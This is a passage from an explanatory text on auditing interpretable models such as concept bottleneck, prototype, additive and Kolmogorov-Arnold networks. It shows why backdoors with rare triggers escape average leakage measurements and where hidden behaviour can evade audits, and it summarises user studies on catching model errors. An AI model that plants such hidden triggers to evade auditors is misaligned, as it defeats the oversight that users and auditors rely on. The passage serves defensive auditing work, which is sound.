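To check whether the model can recommend surgery when there is no bone spur, the auditor sets that concept to 0 and adds up the other positive weights. The highest possible score is −2.5 + 1 + 1 = −0.5, so it never can. With 112 concepts, the same check requires adding at most 112 numbers instead of searching through 2¹¹¹ combinations.

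An auditor can compare two bird species just as easily, by subtracting one species' weights from the other's. Checking whether a species can ever score higher than all 199 others is harder, because a single combination of concepts has to satisfy 199 conditions.

With soft scores, the calculation no longer supports the same conclusion. If the display shows "no" for any score below 0.5, a score of 0.49 for the bone spur still adds 1.47 points. The total can then reach 0.97, and the model recommends surgery while displaying "bone spur: no". An auditor can still calculate the highest possible total, because a weighted sum is largest when each score is at one end of its range. But the calculation has to include any score below 0.5 that the encoder might give a concept displayed as "no".

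### Why averages miss rare behavior

For models with soft scores, an auditor might measure leakage instead. Leakage measurements are averages over many inputs, so they can reveal little about behavior that depends on a rare trigger. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, the entropy H(t) is about 0.00002 bits. No set of scores can contain more information about t than that, because mutual information is never larger than the entropy of either variable.

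The same number limits the effect on measured leakage. Let s be a concept score in a clean model, and let s′ be the same score in a model where the trigger forces it to a fixed value. Anyone who knows s and t can work out s′, so for the correct answer y,

I(s′; y) ≤ I(s, t; y) ≤ I(s; y) + H(t)

The trigger can therefore raise the score's information about the answer by at most 0.00002 bits. With 200 equally common bird species, the answer has an entropy of 7.64 bits, so the concepts-task leakage score could rise by at most 0.000003.

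No realistic test set is large enough to measure a change that small. If the values in the estimate vary by about 1 bit from image to image, 5,800 images give a standard error of about 0.013 bits, which is 600 times the entropy of the trigger. An evaluator would need about 2.5 billion images to bring the error down to 0.00002 bits. The 5,800 images also have only a 0.6% chance of including the trigger.

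A hidden behavior with a tiny average effect can still make the model's answer completely wrong when the trigger occurs. Whoever planted the behavior can also make the trigger appear whenever they like, so a trigger that is rare in test data may be common in use.

An auditor can avoid averaging across inputs by running the head on each input's soft scores, then on the rounded scores, and flagging the input if the answers differ. If it runs while the model is in use, this check would catch a trigger that changes the answer through small differences in the soft scores that rounding removes. It would miss a trigger that changes a displayed concept from "no" to "yes", because both runs would then use the false value. To find that error, someone has to compare the displayed concept with the input.

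### Whether people notice errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on whether a readable model helps people catch its mistakes. The 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions for the apartments in the experiments were the same either way, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

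The main test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for the odd combination and predicted a very high price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants, scaled the prices down to ordinary American levels and gave the same result.

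The third experiment found no such difference. Its 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have given them a better chance to notice the strange layout. In the fourth, with 800 people, the readable model again made people worse at correcting the error, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave participants too much to take in. The effect of the warning supports this, although the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

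Participants understood the simple readable model better, predicting its output more accurately in the two experiments that tested this. But for typical apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box's. In both experiments, participants who used the eight-feature readable model made the largest errors in predicting the model's output and in estimating prices.

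The researchers found the flaw by reading the weights. They saw that each extra bathroom added $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms, and designed the test apartments around it. So the weights helped the researchers look for a failure in advance but distracted participants who were judging one apartment at a time. The participants were lay people working on a single task, and doctors or professional auditors may behave differently.

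*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tests almost exactly the kind of model that the hard-concept guarantee describes. Its models have six yes-or-no concepts, a separately trained encoder and a linear head. In one experiment, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

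| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the model | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy when people could also change concepts | 83% | 83% |
| How often people changed a false concept | 22% | 33% |
| How often people changed a true concept | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

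People changed false concepts more often than true ones, so they were using the display roughly as intended. But they left two thirds of the false concepts unchanged on the sparrows and more than three quarters on the emails. They may have noticed some of these, since a participant could ignore the model and give their own answer without correcting the display. On the emails that the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

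Participants who could change concepts were right on 60% of the sparrow photographs that the model got wrong. Among those who changed at least one concept, the figure was 65%. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to interact may have been more motivated, but they doubt this explains the whole difference, because leaving out participants who never changed a concept made no difference on the emails.

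The sparrow experiment made checking unusually easy. It used only six concepts, and the researchers chose photographs in which all six were clearly visible and verified the labels by hand. Someone checking 112 concepts, some of them not visible in the photograph, would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

Experts may do better, but the evidence is limited. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 dermatology doctors and trainees ten images of skin lesions and a model with 22 concepts. The model was right on seven images. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time on images where they did not change any concepts, which suggests that they trusted it too much. They agreed with its original answer 66% of the time on images where they did change concepts.

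Their own accuracy was 78.6% for those who changed concepts and 78.0% for those who didn't. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer. In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice, and changing concepts again didn't significantly improve accuracy. Bogani and colleagues criticize the small groups and the use of sliders for yes-or-no concepts, which may have made the values hard to interpret. The skin study had only 12 experts, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

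### What the other architectures allow

An auditor can check an additive model the same way as a linear head. The highest possible score is the constant β plus the sum of the curves' highest points. Suppose β is −1, the age curve is never above −3 for people under 30, and the highest points of all the other curves add up to 3.5. The score for anyone under 30 is then at most −0.5, so a model that flags scores above zero will never flag them. This limit holds for every combination of features, including those that no test contains, as long as the auditor has found the true peak of each curve and not just the highest plotted point.

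The result can be too cautious because the highest points may belong to features that never occur together. It also doesn't reveal proxies, such as a neighborhood that stands in for race.

This method gives much looser limits for a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. The auditor can calculate the range of each sum and pass it on to the next curve, but this ignores how the sums depend on one another. For example, the product of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 can be built as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.25, so the calculated range is −0.25 to 1, although the product is never negative. The excess can grow with every layer, until the limits no longer rule out anything of interest. The limits may still be useful for a small network, but the auditor of a large one is in much the same position as with an ordinary network, which can always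 be rewritten as a Kolmogorov-Arnold network.

Neither half of the hard-concept guarantee holds for a prototype network. Its linear head shows how heavily it weights each similarity score, but a similarity score has no true value, so there are no false scores for a user to catch.

The table compares the four architectures, with separate rows for concept bottleneck models with soft and hard concepts.

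| Architecture | Where behavior can hide | What exposes it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, soft scores | Exact score values, side channels, false concepts | Leakage measurements, rounding the scores, switching off side channels, comparing concepts with the input | Rare triggers, and information in scores without true labels |
| Concept bottleneck, hard concepts and readable head | False concepts on unusual inputs | Comparing concepts with the input, reading the head | Decisions that nobody reviews, and concepts that the input doesn't show |
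| Prototype network | The encoder's measure of similarity | Changing one property of an image at a time | Properties that nobody thinks of changing |
| Neural additive model | Narrow spikes, many small effects, proxies | Listing the bends of each curve, adding up the highest points | What a feature stands for, and whether the recorded values are right |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | Combinations of curves across layers | Extracting and testing formulas, calculating ranges in small networks | Unusual combinations of inputs in larger networks |
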